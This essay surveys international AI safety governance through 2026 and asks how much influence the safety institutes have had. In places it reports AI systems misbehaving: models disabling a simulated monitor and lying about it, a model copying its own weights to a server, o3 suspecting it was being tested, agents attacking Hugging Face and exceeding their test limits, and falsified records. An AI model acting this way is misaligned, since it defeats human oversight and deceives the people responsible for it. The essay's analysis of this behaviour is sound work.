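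The summits then moved away from catastrophic risk. Investment, jobs and access to AI were high on the agenda at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. About 60 countries signed its closing statement. The United States and Britain refused, and the British government complained that the statement did too little on national security and global governance.

The AI Impact Summit followed in New Delhi in February 2026, with safety as one of its seven themes. In a foreword to the Safety Report, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, tied AI safety to inclusion and to fair access to data and computing power. Companies again made voluntary commitments, but these covered sharing data on how people use AI and testing models in more languages. The United States signed the summit's text this time, which was probably easier because it placed so few demands on American companies.

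The change happened because each host set its own agenda, the Trump administration disliked talk of safety, and many of the countries that joined after Bletchley had no frontier developer to restrain. Those countries had more reason to ask for computing power and training. The institutes came to use the summits to meet officials rather than to get new promises from companies.

AI companies have gained access to heads of government that no independent safety institute has matched. At the G7 summit in Évian in June 2026, the leaders had a working lunch with technology executives, and France had invited the heads of companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*). A new UN-backed body, the AI for Good Global Commission, also pairs executives with heads of state.

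### Who writes the International AI Safety Report

The scientific assessment promised at Bletchley has continued even though the summits no longer focus on AI safety. The British government commissioned Yoshua Bengio to chair it. An interim version came out in May 2024 and the first full report in January 2025, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* notice. The second edition came out in February 2026, shortly before the New Delhi summit. Staff of Britain's AI Security Institute and of Mila in Montreal run the secretariat.

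Under the rules for the first edition of the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), the chair picks the writers and decides the scope and final wording. Governments nominate an advisory panel, which comments on drafts. If the panel cannot agree, the chair decides, so no government can veto a sentence. Members who still object can have their view noted in a footnote or an appendix.

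The 2026 edition lists 29 countries, including China but not the United States, and three international organisations as having nominated panel members. Senior academic advisers, companies and civil society groups also reviewed drafts, and the writers used their comments where they thought it appropriate. The company reviewers included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, but none of the writers works for a frontier developer.

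At least nine of the 33 writers come from independent institutes or similar research groups:

- **Technical and forecasting groups:** Charlotte Stix of Apollo Research, Anson Ho of Epoch AI, and Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought.
- **Governance groups:** Malcolm Murray of SaferAI, Sam Manning of GovAI, Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, Philip Fox of the KIRA Center in Berlin and Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI.

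Murray led a chapter, and most of the others on the team work at universities. No one from METR is on the list of writers, but the report uses METR's research on the growth of time horizons. It also prints two extracts from the reasoning of OpenAI's o3, taken from the study of scheming by Apollo and OpenAI, in which the model suspects that it is being tested.

The report also lists an approach from its own chair's research among the promising directions for preventing misalignment: AI systems without goals of their own, which Bengio's organization LawZero is working on. The passage is short and appears alongside many other methods, so it hardly distorts the report, but a reader has to know who Bengio is to notice the connection.

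### How the 2026 edition treats loss of control

The report covers eight risks, and loss of control takes up about 8 of the 52 pages on them. That chapter covers only "active" loss of control, in which AI systems undermine oversight. People might also give up control "passively" by relying on AI for too many decisions, a risk the report discusses partly under human autonomy. Readers who think passive loss of control is more likely will find the chapter's emphasis odd.

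Much of the chapter is about laboratory evidence. When researchers told models to achieve a goal at all costs, some disabled a simulated monitor and then made false statements about having done so. In one study, a model copied what it had been told were its own weights to a new server. But models could not reliably complete other steps they would need to survive on their own, such as passing a cloud computing company's identity checks. According to the chapter, such abilities were usually rudimentary and failed in basic ways, and loss of control would require many of them to work together over a long period.

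The same chapter presents the dispute among experts without taking a side. This follows the 2024 rules, which require reports to state where experts agree and explain the reasons for any disagreement. The writers trace the disagreement to ability, propensity and deployment, the three conditions for loss of control. They do not estimate how many experts are in each of the two camps, or how likely loss of control is.

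The report presents both views neutrally and makes no policy recommendations, but its framing still ends up closer to the view of people who worry about loss of control. It describes loss of control as a risk of uncertain likelihood and possibly extreme severity, which might need "substantial advance preparation". Someone who considers the whole scenario implausible would not accept that preparing for it is worth much money. Neutral presentation will have this effect whenever the possible harm is very large and nobody can put a number on its probability.

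Parts of the chapter were out of date within months. In February the writers judged that AI agents could not yet operate autonomously for long periods. The attack by OpenAI's agents in July lasted for days, which weakened one of the reasons for thinking that loss of control was a distant risk. It did not meet the report's definition of loss of control, because people regained control. An annual report cannot keep up with changes this fast, although the team has also published shorter updates between editions.

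Some evidence suggests that lawmakers use the report. Tanner and colleagues summarise a July 2026 meeting where participants said that its three categories, misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks, appear in Chinese AI law. The summary also traces the incident-reporting rules in California's SB 53 partly to the report. The speakers were anonymous and the summary does not quote the laws, so these claims need further checking before they can count as proof.

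### The European code of practice

The EU's AI Act puts special duties on developers of general-purpose models that could cause large-scale harm ("systemic risk" in the Act). The duties are broad, such as assessing and reducing these risks, and a code of practice sets out in detail how developers can meet them. Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must show the European AI Office in some other way that it complies.

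The AI Office organised the drafting and appointed 13 independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. One group dealt with transparency and copyright. The other three took one topic each: assessing systemic risks, reducing them by technical means, and managing them inside a company. Nearly 1,000 people and organisations signed up and commented in meetings and in writing, while the chairs and vice-chairs wrote the text.

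Institutes therefore both commented on drafts and helped lead the groups. SaferAI and The Future Society were among the commenters. Markus Anderljung of GovAI was a vice-chair of the group on company governance, and Daniel Privitera, who runs the KIRA Center, was a vice-chair of the technical group under Bengio. Five of the 13 experts also wrote, advised on or reviewed the 2026 Safety Report: Bengio, Privitera, Anderljung, Rishi Bommasani of Stanford and the former Dutch politician Marietje Schaake. This overlap helps keep the two documents consistent, but a mistake shared by a few people could end up in both.

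The experts published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and the final code in July 2025, two months late. The first draft listed six systemic risks, including loss of control, the use of models to automate AI research, and large-scale discrimination. The final code lists four that every signatory must assess: loss of control, cyberattacks, help with weapons of mass destruction, and harmful manipulation. It no longer treats automated AI research as a separate risk, but mentions it as one way people might lose control.

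Discrimination is no longer on the compulsory list. Developers must still consider whether their models pose other systemic risks, including to fundamental rights, but they have much more freedom to conclude that their models don't. Digital rights groups objected strongly. The chairs could reply that the list covers only risks specific to the most capable models, and that Europe already has laws against discrimination. That reply is partly fair, but existing laws don't fully explain the omission, since Europe also has laws against hacking, which is still on the list.

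The code's first draft referred to independent experts in fairly general terms. The final version requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test a model for systemic risks before release. A signatory may skip this if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if the signatory searched early enough and could not find a qualified evaluator.

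The second exception could matter a great deal, because METR and its peers are too small to test every European release. As the institutes grow, fewer companies will be able to use it. Even with its exceptions, the code goes further than the laws of California and New York.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code went beyond the Act. Company lobbying is one likely reason for the exceptions in the code, and campaigners complained that developers had separate meetings with the chairs. But nobody has published a full record of who proposed which change, so it is rarely possible to attribute a sentence in the code to a company or an institute.

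The AI Office has been able to enforce the underlying duties since August 2026. To do this, it needs to judge whether a company's assessment of loss-of-control risk is any good, and it has contracted METR to help. There is no standard method for such assessments, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* devotes a section to them because so much research remains to be done. The contract gives METR influence over how a regulator with enforcement powers interprets the evidence. It could also put METR in an awkward position if a developer chose it as the outside evaluator, since METR would then be producing evidence for an office that it had taught to judge such evidence.

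### The network of government institutes

Government AI safety institutes have their own international network, which began in San Francisco in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. Members compare their methods and test models together, but the network makes no rules. In one exercise, they checked the safeguards of two models in ten languages, including Kiswahili and Telugu. In late 2025 the members removed "safety" from the network's name, which now refers to measurement, evaluation and science.

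Only governments and the EU can be members of the network, so independent institutes have no vote. They can attend some meetings by invitation, but most of their influence comes through the national bodies. METR, for example, is a partner of the British AI Security Institute and belongs to a consortium that advises the American institute's parent agency. If the British or American institute proposes one of METR's methods to the network, the method will reach ten governments even if METR does not attend.

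The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, has proposed a more formal arrangement in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*. Countries with an established institute would be core members and make the decisions. Countries new to the subject would be associates with access to some shared resources. Universities, companies, international organisations and other countries could be observers, who would join working groups on particular projects and give expert advice.

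Observers would bring skills that small government teams lack. But companies would then help design tests of their own models, and a developer that knows a test well can train a model to pass it. Working groups could reduce this problem by letting companies comment on general methods but not see the test questions. Non-profit institutes do not have the same conflict of interest, though METR has a milder one because it depends on companies for access to their models.

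### The United Nations panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. The Secretary-General chose its 40 members, at most two from any country, from more than 2,600 applicants. Their job is to write an annual summary of the evidence on the opportunities, risks and effects of non-military AI, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*.

The Assembly had set up the panel by consensus, but in February 2026 the United States demanded a vote on the members. It called the panel a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate. The Assembly appointed the members by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States in opposing them, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Ukraine abstained because of the Russian member's links to state institutions.

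The panel elected two chairs, Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. Apart from Bengio, few members represent independent safety institutes. Balaraman Ravindran heads the Centre for Responsible AI, which is part of a university in Madras. Two other members, Bernhard Schölkopf of Germany and Teresa Ludermir of Brazil, were senior advisers to the 2026 Safety Report. The institutes again reach the panel mainly through Bengio and the published research.

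Governments disagreed over how much say they should have in the UN's AI panel. According to Oweke's *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, developing countries wanted a loose link through which governments could guide the panel's administration, and a larger part in nominating experts. Rich countries opposed any such link. Oweke negotiated for the developing countries, but also describes a drawback of close government involvement, which is that the UN's climate panel, the IPCC, takes six or seven years to complete each round of reports.

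| | Safety Report | UN panel | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who chooses the experts** | The chair | The Secretary-General proposes, the General Assembly appoints | An elected bureau, mostly from government nominations |
| **Who approves the text** | The chair | The panel's members | Experts for the main report, governments for the summary |
| **What governments do** | Nominate reviewers | Receive the finished report | Help set the questions, review drafts, approve the summary |
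| **Time per report** | About a year | A year | Six to seven years |

The IPCC's method has governments approve the summaries of its reports, which is a large advantage because they then find it hard to reject the science later. This method would be far too slow for AI. Models changed so much between early 2020 and late 2026 that a report begun at the start of that period would have been obsolete by the end.

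Some doubts about the panel remain despite its independence from governments. Four members have their main job at large American technology companies, as Oweke points out. The resolution that created the panel also left it to write its own rules of procedure. In *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argue that the panel has still not made clear how it understands, secures and demonstrates its independence. Members must disclose their interests, but disclosure helps outsiders only if they can see how the panel handles the conflicts it learns about.

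The panel finished its first report in under five months. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) covers health, education, jobs, human rights and child safety as well as security. The report states that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems "are lacking" and that there is growing evidence of agents violating their instructions. It also cites a growth rate for the length of software tasks AI can complete that matches METR's measurements. The panel describes the institutions that should assess AI independently as "embryonic". A full report is due in 2027 (United Nations, 2026).

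### The Global Dialogue in Geneva

The panel presented its findings at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN forum open to every member state, on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* reports that more than 3,000 people attended, with delegations from 163 countries and over 1,000 other organisations. No earlier meeting on AI had included so many governments. The United States sent a White House adviser, who spoke about adoption and economic growth.

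Institutes could take part like any other organisation, by sending comments beforehand and speaking in open sessions. There were more than 1,500 written submissions, so one from a five-person institute was unlikely to stand out. Some groups worked together instead. Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) describes a coalition, with many members from outside rich countries, that had been preparing joint submissions since the New Delhi summit.

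The Dialogue cannot make rules, and its outcome was a summary by its two chairs. The themes include human rights, children, international cooperation and help for countries to develop and govern AI themselves. A second session will take place in New York in May 2027 and will be the last unless the General Assembly extends the mandate, though the panel's members serve until 2029.

### Whether rich countries and extreme risks get too much attention

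Critics of these processes say that people from rich countries do most of the work, and that these people concentrate on human extinction and loss of control at the expense of harms that are already happening.

The complaint that rich countries dominate is largely correct for the older bodies. Of the organizations that employ the Safety Report's 33 writers, only Concordia AI is clearly based outside Europe and North America. Kenya was the only African founding member of the government network. The UN panel is much more balanced, with 8 of its 40 members from African countries. But the UN counts members by nationality rather than workplace, and some members from poorer countries work in richer ones. Hoda Heidari of Iran, for example, teaches at Carnegie Mellon in Pittsburgh.

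One argument is that rules have to bind the countries where companies build frontier models. The UN panel estimates that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China 15%. An agreement without them would cover almost no frontier models. This is a good reason to include both countries, but it doesn't justify excluding countries such as Kenya, where people use the same models and would suffer from the same disaster. They may also notice problems that a laboratory in California misses, such as safeguards that fail in a language none of its staff speak.

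Another reply is that most countries do not have the experts. The panel found that most governments, including many rich ones, cannot assess a frontier model. This shortage explains the imbalance but does not make it less of a problem, and it supports developing countries' demand for training and computing power.

Exclusion also has a political downside. China has proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization that would help poorer countries develop AI, and in July 2026, 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it. Participants at the meeting that Tanner and colleagues summarise called it mostly an exercise in optics and noted that few African countries had joined. But the organization offers help that governments want, unlike a report on scheming.

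The evidence on extreme risks is more mixed. Loss of control takes up only about a sixth of the Safety Report's pages on risk, far less than critics sometimes imply. However, the 2026 edition dropped bias, privacy, copyright and the environment to concentrate on risks from the most capable models, leaving the rest to bodies such as the UN panel. Discrimination was also taken off the European code's compulsory list. This division of labour makes sense only if the other bodies have comparable power, and the UN panel cannot impose fines.

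In submissions to the Global Dialogue, governments ranked help with building capacity first, while most other groups ranked safety first. Concern about safety therefore extends beyond a few institutes in Berkeley and London, but "safety" in a UN consultation can mean either protecting children from chatbots or keeping control of superhuman systems.

Other critics think these bodies pay too little attention to extreme risks. The Global Call for AI Red Lines asked for a binding agreement by the end of 2026, and with less than a month left, governments had not reached one. Someone who expects dangerous systems within a few years will see the summits after Seoul as wasted time. Both groups of critics can be right, because a declaration meant to cover everything may do little about either discrimination or loss of control.

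### The Manchester Compact

Britain now wants to bring loss of control back to the top of the agenda. Prime Minister Andy Burnham had already said in September that the country would use its presidency of the G20, the group of the largest economies, to broker a global agreement on AI, as Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, reported. On 30 November, Burnham gave the plan a name, the "Manchester Compact", and a core principle, that people must always keep control of AI. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four "guardrails":

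- **Control:** AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- **Openness:** developers tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly.
- **Outside checks:** independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- **Public benefit:** AI serves purposes such as science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The immediate prompt was *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), by de Zoete and Burnikell, the directors of the British institute. They warned that there are "no known methods" for making sure a model always acts as its developers intend, according to Faisal (2026), in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*. The letter also cites METR's estimate of how much faster models are improving, as ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026) reports. Within a month of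 the estimate's publication, the institute, which helps to fund METR, had passed it to a prime minister who was drafting an international agreement.

The G20's members will decide on the proposal by consensus. The compact will need the support of both the United States and China, as Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) points out. The United States voted against the UN panel and may also oppose another attempt at global rules. But the White House Accord already commits six American companies to outside evaluation and internal controls, so the administration has endorsed most of what two of the four guardrails require. In official texts, China has repeatedly called for human control of AI. It may be harder to persuade either country to let foreign experts examine its companies' models.

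Britain will seek international agreement before introducing its own AI law, despite pressure from Parliament, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). A common standard would spare British companies from rules that their competitors do not face. But if the G20 talks drag on or fail, Britain will have neither an agreement nor a law.

The AI Security Institute is due to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami. The standards will matter to the independent institutes mainly because of how they define the "independent experts" in the third guardrail. If the definition excludes anyone a developer pays, METR would qualify, but Accenture would not under its current contract with Anthropic. If it requires only technical competence, each company could keep choosing its own examiner.

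## How much influence the institutes have had

Both the institutes and their critics have reasons to exaggerate how much AI safety research has changed policy. An institute can raise money more easily if it can point to a law it inspired, and the critics' complaint that a small movement has captured the debate depends on that movement being powerful. Influence is also hard to measure, because politicians rarely say whose ideas they have borrowed, much advice is given in private, several groups often recommend the same thing, and nobody can observe the disasters that a rule prevents.

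Political attention can also be mistaken for influence. In May 2024 a bipartisan group of US senators published a roadmap for AI policy with a section called "Safeguarding Against AI Risks". Frazier (2024), in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, took this as a sign of the community's political relevance. The caution in the title was sensible, because a section in a roadmap does not commit Congress to act.

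### Four tests of influence

The most concrete evidence of influence is shared wording. If an unusual phrase or number from a research document later appears in a rule, the drafters probably took it from that research. China's AI safety association, for example, shares phrases with the scientists' statements from Beijing and Venice. But officials can also borrow language for a decision they have already made.

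Research cannot have influenced a rule that came before it, but timing is much weaker evidence that research influenced a later rule. Most rules for frontier models and most papers on AI safety date from after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, so the release may have led to both.

Testimony from decision-makers is most convincing when they name a particular document and have nothing to gain by doing so. Belfield wrote in 2020 that Margrethe Vestager, a European commissioner, had strongly indicated that the EU would base its AI regulation on ethics guidelines that AI researchers had contributed to. But Vestager was describing an intention, before the Commission had published a draft.

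The hardest part of showing that an institute had influence is giving a plausible account of what would have happened without it. If three other groups would have proposed the same rule a month later, the institute that proposed it first made little difference.

The companies' safety frameworks and California's SB 53 share several elements with ARC Evals' proposal, which suggests that the proposal influenced them. The timing is weaker evidence, because Anthropic published its policy before the proposal came out, though probably after discussing it with ARC Evals. METR, as ARC Evals is now called, says it prototyped the scheme, but it has an interest in claiming credit. Without ARC Evals, companies would probably still have published some kind of safety policy, because governments were already asking them for promises in 2023, but they would have had less reason to choose such similar structures.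 The institutes therefore seem to have influenced the form of these policies much more than their strictness.

SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed, is the clearest failure. It still influenced the next bill, SB 53, which kept its computing threshold but not the parts that would have constrained companies most.

### The theory of epistemic communities

Political scientists have a theory of how experts without formal power affect policy. Peter Haas, who gave it its best-known form in 1992, called such experts an epistemic community. They are professionals with recognised expertise who share values, beliefs about what causes a problem, standards for judging evidence and a policy aim. When leaders don't understand a technical problem, they turn to these experts, who define it, suggest answers and often take government jobs. Haas had studied efforts to clean up the Mediterranean, and argued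 that governments supported stricter pollution controls where ecologists from the community had established themselves in the administration. Comparing countries in this way gives at least a rough idea of what would have happened without the experts.

AI safety fits the theory in some respects. Ministers are unsure what the technology will do, and people from the institutes now hold senior posts in Britain's AI Security Institute. But the theory works best when experts agree, and AI researchers disagree widely about loss of control. A leader can therefore choose the experts whose advice is most welcome, and a policy that seems to show their influence may reflect the leader's own preference.

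Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, used a looser definition, that of a community with shared values and methods of producing knowledge. They asked which social, intellectual and organisational practices hold the AI safety field together. Their ethnography, a close description of a group's habits and beliefs, covered web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions.

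Researchers have concluded that the overlapping communities around effective altruism, existential risk and longtermism (the view that improving the far future is a moral priority) have merged into one. Recruitment and research now reinforce each other. A student might read *Superintelligence* in a university club, choose a career on the advice of people they met there, join an AI company and spend the evenings reading safety papers on the community's forums. Because members work in companies, universities and policy organisations, their ideas keep reaching all three.

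Ahmed told Hendrix in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (2024) that the study began in 2022, when Sam Bankman-Fried's money seemed likely to strengthen an already close-knit community. Some computer science professors used grants from his fund to buy time away from teaching without looking into the ideas behind the money. Ahmed asked the co-authors why the study would matter if the community had dissolved by 2023. The fund collapsed, but the community kept growing.

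The ethnography is good evidence of how an idea can get from a forum to a ministry, but it does not trace any particular idea into a rule. Ahmed and colleagues also chose not to examine the rival "AI ethics" community in depth. Many young fields have forums, mentors and sympathetic donors, so without that comparison it is unclear which habits are specific to AI safety. The paper appeared in a special issue of the journal *First Monday* whose authors reviewed one another's work. The issue's editors told Hendrix that reviewers elsewhere had discouraged the authors from writing about power. That may be true, but reviewers who share an outlook can miss the same mistakes, which is one of the main complaints about AI safety research.

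### What conference papers show

If the institutes have influenced other scientists, their subjects should appear in ordinary computer science research. In 2026 a small team, with a grant from a training organisation in the field, classified all 55,794 papers that three leading machine learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) had accepted since 2019. The team used a language model to sort the papers by title and abstract into four classes: AI safety; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; and general capabilities. The safety class contained 2,328 papers, and its share rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026. The 2026 figure excludes NeurIPS, which takes place at the end of the year.

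The team then searched the papers' first pages and acknowledgements for names from a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. In 2019, 5 of the 9 safety papers named at least one. In 2026, 150 of 954 did, or about 16%. Across all years, 120 papers credited Open Philanthropy, and 10 credited the next most common philanthropic funder.

These figures could mean that the institutes started a subject which ordinary researchers then took over. Papers with a connection grew thirtyfold, from 5 to 150, but papers without one grew from 4 to 804. That would be a considerable success, though there are several reasons for caution:

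- **Small numbers:** with only 9 papers in 2019, a single paper changes that year's share by 11 percentage points.
- **Missing links:** the team estimates that it overlooked about 10% of affiliations, and it could not obtain the full text of 45 safety papers from 2026.
- **Companies:** the list of organisations includes Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, so independent institutes account for fewer than 150 papers.
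- **Missing publications:** METR and ARC put out much of their work as reports and online posts, which the conferences never see.

The classification matters most. The team adjusted the model's instructions until the results looked fair by the team's own criteria, which is a weaker check than measuring the errors against human readers. The largest category was interpretability, with 657 papers, and another 298 dealt with adversarial robustness, or resistance to inputs designed to fool a model. Many researchers study these topics for reasons unrelated to loss of control. The subjects most typical of the institutes were rare, with 34 papers on scheming and deception in eight years and 9 on methods for containing untrusted models. Much of the growth probably reflects the popularity of research on language models rather than agreement with the institutes about the danger.

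### A proposed code for alignment research

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) cites Ahmed and colleagues' observation that the field relies heavily on trust and reputation. A minister needs a better way to tell which findings are sound, so Navaie proposes eight principles. Researchers would publish their methods and data, report failures as well as successes, and match their claims to their evidence. They would let independent teams try to break their results, preserve their data and code, and test systems by attacking them. They would also list what they do not know and state which decisions a result can support.

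The requirements increase with the stakes. An exploratory idea needs little more than a clear label, but a claim that justifies a government decision should meet all eight principles. Researchers could withhold dangerous or commercially sensitive material from the public if they showed it to vetted outsiders or published it later, but a named committee would have to record why. METR's estimate of how much faster Anthropic is improving its models would probably face the strictest requirements, since it has reached the British prime minister. To comply, METR and Anthropic would need to let another team check the redacted evidence.

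Navaie has little evidence about current practice. In a pilot of ten alignment papers, none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an outside attack on its central claim, though nine discussed their limitations. One person judged all ten papers, and the sample is so small that the true share of papers citing such checks could be as high as 28%.

A separate trial scored eight well-known papers from 0 to 2 on each principle. Navaie writes that independent verification scored near zero in every group of papers, but the published average is near zero only for papers on attacking models. The other groups averaged 0.75 or 1. Most of the eight papers came from OpenAI, Anthropic or DeepMind, so the trial provides little evidence about independent institutes.

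Anyone who adopts the code when others don't does extra work while competitors publish faster. Conferences and funders could solve this by requiring everyone to follow it. Navaie suggests that funders spend 5–10% of their safety research budgets on attempts to refute prominent claims. Coefficient Giving could start such a programme quickly, although it would be funding both the claims and the attempts to refute them.

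### Whether long-term risks crowd out present harms

Critics often complain that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI already causes. A 2023 editorial in *Nature*, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, called on people to stop discussing "tomorrow's AI doomsday". In *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models*, Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues (2024) reviewed 167 papers on harms such as discrimination, privacy violations and exploited labour, and argued that Britain's first AI summit and the G7's work on AI had neglected these harms in favour of speculative catastrophes. Their review documents a wide range of harms, but it did not measure how officials divided their time.

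Hoes and Gilardi tested the complaint that warnings of existential risk distract the public from AI's present harms in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines about AI catastrophes, others read headlines about present harms or benefits, and a control group read nothing. The catastrophe headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms, which participants considered more likely than catastrophes.

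In the second experiment, however, people who had read about catastrophes rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction for the large number of comparisons, the difference fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance, and it did not recur in the larger third experiment.

News coverage does not support the complaint either. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) examined reporting from 27 countries, none of them in Latin America, and found that existential risks came fifth of six categories, ahead of only environmental risks. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) also questions whether warnings about extinction caused the hype and investment that critics blame on them. It suggests the simpler explanation that ChatGPT set off the investment, which then made people worry more about extinction.

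*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the experiments leave open how institutions set agendas and distribute money, expertise and regulators' attention. Members of the public can worry about two risks at once, but officials have limited time and reports have limited space. In one case that supports the critics, the European code of practice dropped discrimination from its compulsory list of risks but kept loss of control.

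### Whether the warnings help large companies

Critics also say that warnings about catastrophe suit the largest AI companies. Some argue that the companies want expensive rules because smaller rivals could not afford to follow them. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, argues almost the opposite, that the companies talk about future dangers to avoid rules on present ones. Cigarette makers answered evidence of harm by calling for more research, whereas AI executives, according to Kayser-Bril, point to far greater dangers ahead and claim that only they can control them.

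Kayser-Bril notes that executives including Elon Musk called for a moratorium on new language models in March 2023, but that none of them observed one. That September, the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the industry's warnings about extinction and then praised the voluntary rules that companies had designed in the United States. This shows that the warnings were useful to the companies, but not that the companies planned this effect. Kayser-Bril thinks executives more likely noticed that the warnings helped them than agreed on them in secret.

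Several of the largest companies fought SB 1047, which suggests they did not want costly rules. The state laws that followed exempt small companies from their main duties, but a company just above the revenue limit would still bear a heavier burden, relative to its revenue, than a much larger one. A $5 million audit would cost 1% of revenue at a company with revenue of $500 million, but 0.01% at one with $50 billion.

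Kayser-Bril's version fits the record better, because most of the large companies have preferred voluntary promises to strict laws. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes a related habit, "safety-washing", in which company leaders warn of grave danger and then argue that they must build the technology before someone less responsible does. But a warning can be correct even if it is convenient for an executive, and safety groups have campaigned for audits and penalties that the companies fought. The criticism applies more to work such as METR's assessments, which can make a company look responsible even though the company decides how much the assessors see.

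### Whether a small group speaks for everyone

The people who warn of catastrophe often share friends, funders and training. Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, reports that many Bay Area safety researchers have close friends or partners in their own office or at an AI company. Coefficient had given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups and researchers working on the transition to advanced AI. Critics cited by Transformer think these close ties spread intellectual fashions. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety attributes the enthusiasm for a detailed kind of interpretability research to Anthropic's leaders and grantmakers connected with them. Other researchers compare studies of scheming to the ape-language experiments of about 50 years ago, in which scientists tended to see what they hoped to find.

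The institutes usually justify publishing online first by citing speed. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which is like three years elsewhere. This is a fair reason, but it does not explain why the AI Alignment Forum requires even professional alignment researchers to earn the trust of existing members before joining.

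*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* argues that wealthy parties in the global North put existential risk first and pay too little attention to people who are already suffering, citing disinformation in Kenya as an example.

One reply is that the field is less uniform than it looks from outside. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports interviews with 17 experts, whose answers varied considerably on what they expected to happen, how to prevent a catastrophe and what mistakes the field had made. But people can disagree about strategy while sharing assumptions that outsiders would question. An analysis of more than 6,000 papers found only fragile links between researchers in AI safety and those in AI ethics, so some of the best-informed critics have little contact with safety researchers.

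The head of the French institute CeSIA complains that hardly anyone in power hears the institutes' warnings. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* reports that of 1,534 written submissions to the UN's Global Dialogue, only one contained the word "takeover" and 15 mentioned "superintelligence", while 518 mentioned "cyber". Of 97 meetings about AI that senior European Commission officials held in 2023, 84 were with industry, 12 with civil society and one with academics. In the United States, the paper counts 40 members of Congress, about 7% of the total, who have publicly discussed loss of control or human-level AI.

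The head of CeSIA admits to having a stake in the argument that funders should pay for more advocacy, since CeSIA does that kind of work. A keyword search also misses submissions that describe the same danger in other words, and the essay says that many think tanks avoid naming the risks in public. Still, the figures make it unlikely that the institutes dominate the debate. The institutes seem to have far more influence over technical standards and expert reports than over what most politicians think about.

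### Whether the 2026 incidents mattered more

In Washington, the incidents of 2026, in which agents from several companies went beyond the limits of their tests, seem to have changed policy more than the institutes' research did. The vice-president mocked worries about safety in February 2025, but the same administration signed the White House Accord in September 2026, after the incidents.

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European code were all finished before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, so the attack cannot explain them. Illinois's governor signed its audit law that month, probably too soon for the attack to have affected the text. In these places, research and advocacy had produced rules before there was a dramatic event to justify them.

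Research also affected how people understood the incidents. METR and Redwood could examine the agents' reasoning because they had spent years studying such behaviour. Without them, governments might have treated the attack as an ordinary hacking case and asked only for better network security. Even so, an incident tends to focus attention on similar incidents. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, written before the July attack, says that Anthropic's Fable 5 model had brought a brief period of attention but that policymakers were still worried about the wrong risks. They were already familiar with hacking. The falsified records that researchers found at OpenAI are closer to what the institutes fear, but they make a less vivid story and are harder to address with a cybersecurity rule.
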